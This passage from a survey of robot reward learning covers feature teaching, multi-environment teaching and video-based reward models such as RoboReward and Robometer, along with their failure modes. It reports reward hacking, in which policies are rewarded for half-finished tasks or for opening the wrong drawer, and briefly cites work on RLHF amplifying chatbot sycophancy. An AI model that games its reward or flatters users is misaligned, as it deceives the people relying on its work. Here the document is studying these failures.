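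Twelve people then taught the system how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance kept from it. After as few as 25 questions, they rated the adjusted features as matching their preferences better than the original ones. Ratings improved further with 50 questions and then leveled off. Six people broadly agreed about sharp utensils, but the other six held five different views, so a household robot could not simply use the average.

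In simulation, the method had trouble with the cases that motivated it. The learned features still responded to distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, because randomly chosen questions didn't cover these situations well enough. With a full cup, the laptop feature had low values almost everywhere, so it gave little guidance about which path was safer. These problems did not appear in the user study, which used a few fixed levels of sharpness and heat. However, the participants judged the features on a screen, and no robot acted on them.

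### Teaching in more than one room

If every demonstration takes place at the desk, the features "near a laptop" and "near electronics" always have the same value. If both features total d more on one path than on another, the paths' rewards differ by (w₁ + w₂)·d, where w₁ is the weight on "near a laptop" and w₂ is the weight on "near electronics". We can learn only the sum of the weights from these demonstrations, so (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) all fit equally well. More demonstrations at the desk would not distinguish them. In a room with a phone and no laptop, the difference is w₂·d, so a demonstration in which a person steers around the phone rules out (−1, 0).

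Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment allows differences between paths that the first doesn't, even unlimited feedback in the first cannot rule out some wrong rewards that the second would expose. Each piece of feedback acts as an inequality, w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0, where the person prefers path A to path B. Their method, HSCOT, lists all the inequalities available in a set of training environments. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new ones, then picks demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops in the same way until it has covered the list.

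The researchers generated 50 maps for each of two simulated grid worlds and held out ten for testing. Rewards taught with HSCOT had no regret on the new maps in one world and almost none in the other, for all four kinds of feedback. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantially more regret. With demonstrations in the simpler world, HSCOT used 4.3 maps on average and random teaching used 5.2, so spreading demonstrations over more maps is not enough on its own.

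With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies that the person rejected many other paths. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two paths, even ones with different starting points.

HSCOT assumes a teacher who knows the true reward, answers perfectly and has a full description of each training environment, so its results show what good teaching could achieve more than what an ordinary user would. It also can't compensate for a missing feature. GIFT requires less from the user because the language model guesses the broader rule from a few demonstrations, but a demonstration with a phone provides actual evidence for that rule. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method takes about 50 questions to adjust each feature and addresses changes in the state of a familiar object. The three teams used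 different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which remedy works best.

If the designer knows where the robot will work, the questions can also concentrate on what matters there. The usual way to choose a question is to pick the one that should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this wastes questions on weights that make no difference in the new setting. If the new home has no stove, for example, the robot doesn't need to know how far to stay from one. Their method picks the question that maximizes

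E[f(R_w, R_w′)]

Here w and w′ are two sets of weights that would still be plausible after the answer, and f measures how well their rewards agree about behavior in the new setting.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method in Assistive Gym's simulated feeding task, changing the robot instead of the objects. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, while the reward was for a Jaco arm. The robot had to learn where the patient wanted the spoon. Three versions of the method, each with a different measure of agreement, learned rewards that fit the Jaco arm better than those learned from the usual questions. The improvement was as large as 85% across this and two other experiments. The feeding reward was very simple, since only the spoon's position was unknown, and simulated people gave all the answers. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward agreed with the true one, but did not test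 whether a Jaco arm trained on it could feed a patient.

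## General reward models that score video of a robot

A reward learned from demonstrations at one desk, or from recordings of one feeding robot, covers a single task, so training the robot to fold towels as well requires new demonstrations or comparisons. General reward models could avoid this repeated work. Such a model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs a score for how well the robot carried out the instruction. It doesn't need a list of features or measurements of where the objects are, so in principle one model could score any task in any home with a camera.

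Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a large AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. They produce three kinds of output, and in *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each. One judges which of two moments in a video is closer to the goal, one estimates how much of the task is done, and one decides whether the task is complete. The progress model had to choose among eleven values from 0 to 1. It picked the correct one only 13.9% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing, though it came within 0.2 about half the time. The correct value was defined as the share of the video that had elapsed, which may not match how much of the task was done. Even so, policies that used these progress scores did better than policies that only imitated demonstrations, in simulation and on four real tasks.

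A developer can use the score to reward a policy during reinforcement learning, to choose among possible actions before the robot moves, or to grade a finished policy without a human evaluator. Training is the most demanding of these uses, because a policy in training tends to find whatever behavior the model scores too highly.

### Learning from videos of people

Videos of robots are scarcer than videos of people doing things with their hands. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) was an early attempt to train a reward model on videos of people. The model, DVD, receives two videos and estimates the probability that both show the same task. It was trained on crowdsourced clips of people performing everyday actions and a small number of robot demonstrations. To give the robot a new task, a person supplies one video of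 it. A second network predicts the video that each of many possible action sequences would produce, and the robot carries out the sequence that DVD rates as most similar to the person's video.

The researchers recorded a real robot arm in front of a file cabinet and then tested it at a toy kitchen it had never seen. After training with human videos of six kinds of action, DVD led the arm to close the kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts. With robot videos alone, the arm succeeded 5 times, no better than with random movements. In a task absent from training, pushing a tissue box to the left, it succeeded 14 times with human videos and at most 8 times without them. Human videos of twelve kinds of action led to fewer successes than videos of six, with only 10 and 9 on the two tasks. The tasks were also coarse, and judging whether a door has closed is much easier than judging whether someone would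 be happy with a folded shirt.

### Making failures out of successes

A reward model has to recognize failure, and robot datasets contain few examples of it. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes could score very well by labeling every video a success. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from the successful demonstrations in two ways.

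One way to get examples with different scores is to keep the video and change the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video would show complete failure if the instruction were to clean the pot, but partial progress if it were to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot at least moved the pepper. The language model GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans four instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A smaller model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores don't fit.

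The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ends before the pepper reaches the pot. In both cases the score depends only on the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change toward the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements not met |
| 4 | One minor requirement not met |
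| 5 | All requirements met |

The researchers chose a progress score after comparing reward types in simulation. Policies learned faster from a model that estimated progress than from one that gave only a yes or no, and people can apply a five-point scale more consistently than a continuous one.

They also added videos from RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators at different sites give robots tasks and score the results. These videos include real failures. The team used a total of 45,072 scored examples to fine-tune two vision-language models, RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

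### How far off the scores are

For their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, Lee and colleagues had a person check every example and discard those with an unjustified score. It contains 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows six of the 22 models:

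| Rank | Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may be partly due to how the benchmark was built. The model screened the manufactured examples, so any it rejected never reached the test, and the human checkers could read its reasoning. On the RoboArena videos, which human evaluators scored, it drops to fifth. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

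Training the 4B model without the manufactured failures raised its error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450, but hardly changed its error on RoboArena. Leaving out only the shortened videos raised the whole-benchmark error to 1.075.

Average errors also hide large differences between settings. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos, but 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot reaching for and unfolding a towel. None of the 22 models had an error below 1.0 on the towel videos, so there is particular reason to doubt their scores for laundry.

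Lee and colleagues tested whether accurate scores lead to good policies. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. The correlation between a version's scoring accuracy and its policies' success was 0.83. This is good evidence that a more accurate reward model usually produces better policies. It doesn't show that a reward model with a low average error is safe to train on, because the average gives all errors equal weight.

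Suppose 100 failed attempts at opening a drawer should each score 1. A model that gives them all a 2 has an average error of 1, but it ranks every failure below a success. Another model scores 99 correctly and gives a 5 to the one in which the gripper rests beside the handle. Its average error is 0.04, but a policy can learn to rest the gripper there every time, a weakness the feeding robot's reward also had.

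### Training a real arm on the scores

Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm on two tasks that the reward models hadn't seen, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. In one condition a person watched each attempt and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the other two, a model scored the video from 1 to 5. Success rates over 20 trials were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
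|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Of the two reward models, the one that did better on the benchmark also produced better policies, but the person's rewards worked best. Two models and 20 trials per task are weak evidence that better benchmark results generally lead to better policies.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, made scoring mistakes that a person would notice immediately. It gave a 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and dropped to its right, leaving the drawer closed, but a 2 to a video in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a video whose final frame showed the monkey apparently still hanging above the towel.

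When the researchers asked the model to describe each video, it identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But it also described fingers closing around the drawer handle and a monkey being placed on the towel, neither of which was clearly visible. The researchers suspect that the model fills in what usually happens in such scenes. If so, it will tend to overrate the failed attempts that look most like successes.

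### Robometer's two training signals

Lee and colleagues needed a score for every failure, but most recordings of failed attempts have none. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used these unscored recordings in *ROBOMETER* by training one model on two signals.

The first is progress within a video. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t receives the target t/T, so the task counts as half done at the fourth of eight frames. This rule doesn't make sense for a failed attempt, because the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and get no further.

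The second signal is a comparison between videos. The model sees two videos with one instruction and predicts which of them carries it out better. Nobody has to decide how far the failed attempt got, because it is enough to know that a successful one was better. The pairs come from three sources:

- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores
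- a video of the requested task and a video of some other task, which gets a progress target of zero throughout
- a successful video and a version of it that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. Training minimizes the sum of the errors on progress, on comparisons and on whether the task is complete. The training dataset, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts.

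The researchers tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. It had to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a value of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The table also shows a more common test, the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful videos:

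| Model | Ranking of attempts | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Robometer, with comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Robometer, with comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Comparisons and failures doubled the ranking score but barely changed the correlation with time. A stopwatch would get a correlation of 1, since its reading rises steadily during a successful video. A high correlation with time is therefore very little evidence that a model can recognize failure.

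Robometer's better rankings also led to better learning on a real robot arm. With Robometer's scores as the reward, the arm's success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object.

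The models were also used to detect failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks. Robometer averaged an F1 score of 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed failures and false alarms lower it. Robometer did worst on folding a towel, where it scored 0.58, the same as a simple method that uses only the uncertainty of the robot's policy.

Specially trained reward models may not stay ahead of general-purpose methods. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested a general-purpose method on 500 pairs of videos from RoboRewardBench, and the method picked the video with more progress more often than either RoboReward 8B or Robometer did. The method prompts an ordinary vision-language model for a score and computes a continuous value from the model's output, whereas a simpler judge would take only a whole number.

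Liang and colleagues acknowledge that even a million recordings may not include rare and subtle failures. Their model also can't detect forces or a weak grip until the effects become visible. They did not train it to recognize dangerous situations, and they suggest adding a separate output for safety. In the example of the woman at the lunch table, the model would probably score the task as complete even if the robot carried the knife to the kitchen with the blade pointing forward.

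### A score that rises while the nuts spill

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models need far more recordings of bad behavior. They tested three models. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, GVL asks GPT-5 to analyze a video frame by frame, and Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress. They used RoboArena videos to check how often each model ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as the human evaluator.

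For picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid-60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%, not far above chance.

In one video, a robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate. Some landed beside the plate, but GVL and ReWiND kept raising the score from frame to frame. In both videos, the robot moved steadily toward the end of its task, and in the models' training data such movement nearly always accompanied success. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress and too little to what people dislike.

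In a further test, GVL received examples of failure along with its instructions, without being retrained. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use. Also adding a score for every moment of a failed attempt, which showed the model when the reward should drop, improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

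Because no human had scored the individual moments, the researchers asked GVL for ten sets of scores for a pair of attempts and kept a set that agreed with the human evaluator about which attempt was better. The examples also came from the same tasks on which they tested the model. In a new home, someone would first need a recording of the robot failing at the job.

Recordings of robot failures are scarce because failures take time, damage equipment and can hurt people, and because researchers who train robots by imitation usually discard the recordings. Tian and colleagues mainly want laboratories and companies to keep the failures they already record. They also call for supplementing real failures with synthetic ones from simulators and video-generating models.

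One objection to their diagnosis is that the models lack information about force and touch, which a camera doesn't register, rather than examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts accurately without feeling the forces. This is convincing for a lid that hits a bowl or nuts on a table, but less so for care tasks like those in Assistax, where images often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. Training on more failure videos wouldn't help a model detect failures that aren't visible.

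Another proposal is to have the model estimate its uncertainty and withhold high scores when that uncertainty is high. Tian and colleagues consider this very hard to do with only recordings of successes, because measuring how often the model scores a failure as a success requires recordings of failures. A designer could also write formal rules that a computer can check, but such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world.

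### The same video under another wording

A general reward model's score also depends on the instruction it receives. One resident may ask the robot to clear the table and another to take the dishes to the kitchen, and if both mean the same thing, the same video should get the same score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per recording. The paraphrases changed single words, changed the grammar, or described the goal in a different way.

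Rewording alone could change the verdict on identical behavior from failure to success. This problem was common in both commercial and open models, and it got worse as the paraphrases diverged from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly before answering were not reliably better. Models trained as reward models were substantially more stable, which is a reason to use them even when a general-purpose model is just as accurate on a single wording.

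Other researchers have started to include this check in their tests. *D&A* (2026), for example, evaluates reward models on 14 tasks with a two-armed robot, including sorting candy and building a tower of blocks. It scores each video under ten different instructions.

The wording of the task description usually stays fixed during training. If that wording leads the reward model to score attempts too high, the error lasts for the whole run instead of averaging out over thousands of attempts.

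### Rewarded for a job half done

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a robot is trained with a reward model that is too generous. A simulated arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and its only reward came from a vision-language model that judged from video whether the task was complete. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from the model rose, but the arm never completed the task. This is reward hacking. Picking up the nut is easier than fitting it onto the peg, so when both can earn the reward, training does little to reinforce the harder step.

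Their remedy, Demo2Reward, makes use of the sensitivity to wording. It searches for an instruction under which the model makes fewer mistakes:

1. A person or a scripted controller demonstrates the task a few times, and a person marks when it is complete.
2. The program cuts each demonstration into many clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments. Most of these clips show an unfinished task.
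3. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and examples of wrong verdicts, and proposes a new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better on all the clips, and repeats the search for 100 steps.

The score is

O(p) = TNR(p) + 0.01 · TPR(p)

Here p is the instruction, TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small factor makes accepting an unfinished clip count a hundred times as much as rejecting a finished one.

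In a task where the arm had to put a can in its place, the model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. Its score was 0.739 + 0.01, or about 0.75. With the best new instruction, it rejected all the unfinished clips and accepted 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of about 1.007. If the same rates held during training, an arm that stopped early would receive no reward, and one that finished the job would receive 0.69 on average. The missed rewards would slow learning, but finishing would still be the best behavior.

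An instruction that makes the model always answer "no" would score almost as high, at 1.000, but the arm would learn nothing from it. The search sometimes gets stuck on such instructions, so the researchers ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

The new instructions improved success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. RoboReward, which was trained on videos of real robots, didn't lead to success on any of the four. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-defined success criterion. After about 100 attempts, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

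Some of the instructions were odd, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper made it look red to the model. Such a description fits one model and one camera view, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the view changes between the demonstrations and the training. In a home, moving a lamp might change the view enough to cause this problem.

The clips also limit what the search can correct. Every failure clip is an unfinished part of a competent demonstration, so the program learns to reject a lid that isn't on the pot yet. No clip shows a lid that knocks over a glass before landing on the pot, and nothing in the search would favor an instruction to reject this.

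## Opening the wrong drawer while the success rate rises

When a reward model accepts half-finished jobs, as in the nut-and-peg task, the success rate stays at zero, so anyone who measures it will notice the problem. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task.

A simulated robot arm in front of a three-drawer cabinet is told to "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the attempt fails and the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it began, it is a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot carried out the requested action on the wrong thing. In a home, this could mean bringing someone the wrong pill bottle. The remaining failures count as "other", and in most of them the arm gets very little done.

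The arm started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per training run. In some runs, the reward was the estimate by Robometer, the reward model of Liang and colleagues, of the probability that the task was complete. In others, it was the simulator's own completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open at the end. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

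| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs with Robometer raised both success and wrong-object failures. The completion signal also raised success, but its effect on wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The starting policy, the cabinet and the training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. RoboReward-8B, Lee and colleagues' model, had much the same effect as Robometer.

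The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Liang and colleagues criticized RoboReward for this kind of error, but their own model has a similar weakness.

The researchers also ran policies trained in simulation on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to the same dimensions. Before reinforcement learning, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. After training on Robometer it did so in 24.2%, and after training on the completion signal in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points,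 but each of the three Robometer runs had more of these failures than any of the three completion runs.

### Why two common checks pass

Here the reward model passes two checks that developers commonly make before trusting one. It separates successes from failures, and the success rate rises during training.

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of separation. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that it equals the probability that a random member of one group, here the successes, scores higher than a random member of the other, here the failures. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures, compared with 0.914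 for successes against failures of other kinds.

The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 352 (83%) were other failures and 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures:

0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Something similar happened in a second set of experiments, which used a different cabinet layout and a policy that already had some training on reward models. There, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, worse than guessing, but the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

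The success rate did not reveal the problem either. It rose 3.7 points less with Robometer than with the completion signal. That difference is too small to be sure of, and a developer who relies on a reward model usually has no completion signal to compare with.

To test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names, Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts, changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every outcome, so the score clearly depends on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened only the top drawer averaged 0.60 and should now have scored higher. RoboReward-8B failed the same test. In a case study in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), two RoboReward models made a similar error, giving a 4 and a 5 to an outcome that deserved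 a 1. The case study suggests that such models often rely on coarse cues about objects and actions.

Training Robometer on mismatched videos and instructions didn't prevent this, probably because two tasks picked from a million recordings usually differ in more than the object. A model can then tell most such pairs apart without learning which object the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene.

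### Which outcomes become more common

In the second set of experiments, most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had failed in a different way before training. Across attempts matched by starting conditions, 189 of these other failures became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly converted attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

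A simple rule predicts this. It comes from an idealized form of reinforcement learning that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy:

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its reward, π₀ is the initial policy and π is the new one. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's rollouts. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. (In the formulas for human choice, β had the opposite role, since a large value there meant a strong response to reward.)

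To find the best policy, write r(τ) as β · log exp(r(τ)/β) and combine the logarithms. The objective becomes

−β · E[log(π(τ) / (π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)))]

The denominator inside the logarithm becomes a proper probability distribution once we divide it by its total, Z:

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

The objective then equals −β · KL(π‖π\*) + β · log Z. The last term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole trajectories.

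Adding up all the rollouts with the same outcome, c, gives the new share of that outcome:

new share of c = old share of c × M(c) / M

M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with outcome c, and M is the average over all initial rollouts.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every rollout got the average score for its outcome, then with β at 0.5 the multipliers would be e^1.28 ≈ 3.60 for successes, e^1.22 ≈ 3.39 for wrong-object failures and e^0.36 ≈ 1.43 for other failures. Their weighted average, M, would be about 2.08. The share of successes would therefore grow by a factor of 3.60/2.08, or about 1.7, and the share of wrong-object failures by 3.39/2.08, or about 1.6.

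| | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| β = 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| β = 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Successes score higher than wrong-object failures, but both become more common because both score far above the other failures they replace. In the last row, the success rate has quadrupled but the robot opens the wrong drawer in nearly a third of attempts, so harder training doesn't quickly solve the problem.

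If the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and an outcome's share changes by a factor of about

1 + (average reward for the outcome − average reward overall) / β

So with light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, which was 0.32 here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Light training makes agreement more common if agreeing with the user earns a higher average reward than correcting them.

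As the penalty weakens, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. In the second set of experiments, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.70 and successes 0.63. With one score per outcome, the formula first raises success from 23% to about 36% at a β of 0.5, then cuts it to 4% at a β of 0.02, where wrong-object failures make up the rest. Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse with a more limited training method, which left the policy unchanged and only learned to choose among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise that the policy turns into movements. In one run on the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. A developer would notice a collapse like this but miss the milder form, in which success rises.

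Stopping early doesn't avoid the milder form. A quarter of the way through training in the second set of experiments, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points. By the end, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points, and wrong-object failures had grown at every checkpoint in between.

Real training only approximates the formula, which can make the initial policy's existing behaviors more or less likely but can't add new ones. The researchers applied the formula to the individual scores of the 512 initial attempts, with β set to match the rise in reward from training. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight Robometer runs, so the formula correctly predicted that wrong-object failures would rise but underestimated the increase.

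### Three ways to place two cubes

The rule also has to specify what an outcome competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the overall average is the right comparison. But in Luo and colleagues' other task, the arm has to put a bright red target cube on a wooden block, and next to the target is a decoy cube that is either blue or nearly the same red. In half of the demonstrations, the decoy was stacked, and the initial policy chose mostly by position, often reaching for the same spot whichever cube was there. If training makes the policy favor one position, it stacks the cube in that position more often and the other cube less often, so stacking the wrong cube competes with stacking the right one.

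Robometer, it turned out, preferred one of the positions. With the nearly red decoy, the right cube averaged 0.73 when the arm had taken it from the second position and 0.55 from the first. The decoy averaged 0.67 and 0.52. The researchers therefore made the following predictions before training:

- With the right cube in the first position and the nearly red decoy in the second, the wrong stack outscores the right one, 0.67 to 0.55, so wrong stacks should become more common. They rose from 20% to 69%.
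- With the two cubes swapped, the right stack outscores the wrong one, 0.73 to 0.52, so wrong stacks should not become more common. They fell from 18% to zero.
- With the right cube in the first position and training split between the nearly red and the blue decoy, the blue one matters most. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, and the policy makes one choice of position for both decoys, so it should learn to favor the right cube's position. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

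When the reward was the simulator's measure of success, wrong stacks disappeared in all three placements. With Robometer as the reward, swapping the cubes was enough to change the learned behavior from wrong to right. A developer who tested only the second placement would have concluded that the reward was fine.

### A check before training

Since the rule needs only rollouts from the initial policy, it can serve as a check before any training:

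1. Run the initial policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward under consideration.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, training will probably make them more common.

The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, while a single training run took 5,040. Without a simulator, a person can label the rollouts from video. On the real arm's 120 trials before reinforcement learning, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check gives a clear warning on real video too.

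Luo and colleagues ran it on nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The re-rendered reward in the table is the fix they propose, described below.

| Task | Reward | Wrong-object score | Score to beat | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
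| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, right cube first | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, right cube second | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoys | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, right cube first | Re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

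All nine predictions held, and the researchers had made seven of them before training. The small rise in the fifth row matches the one under the completion signal. This is a good record, but the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the arm still failed most drawer attempts after training.

Choosing the right comparison in step 4 also takes some understanding of the policy. In the seventh row, the wrong stacks' 0.52 was well above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts. Someone using the drawer task's comparison would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared. The researchers knew that the policy chose by position because they had swapped the cubes and watched what it did.

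A larger limitation is that somebody has to name the failure in advance. The formula isn't specific to wrong objects, so the same check could cover rollouts in which a robot brings in the dishes but reaches across the woman's face. But unless somebody labels these rollouts separately, they count as successes, and their high scores look correct. The failure also has to occur in the initial rollouts, because the check needs examples of it. A failure that happens in 1% of attempts has about a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 rollouts.

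### Putting the other drawer back

If the check gives a warning, the developer has to change the reward. The researchers first tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer". This made the ranking worse, because naming the top drawer had raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one.

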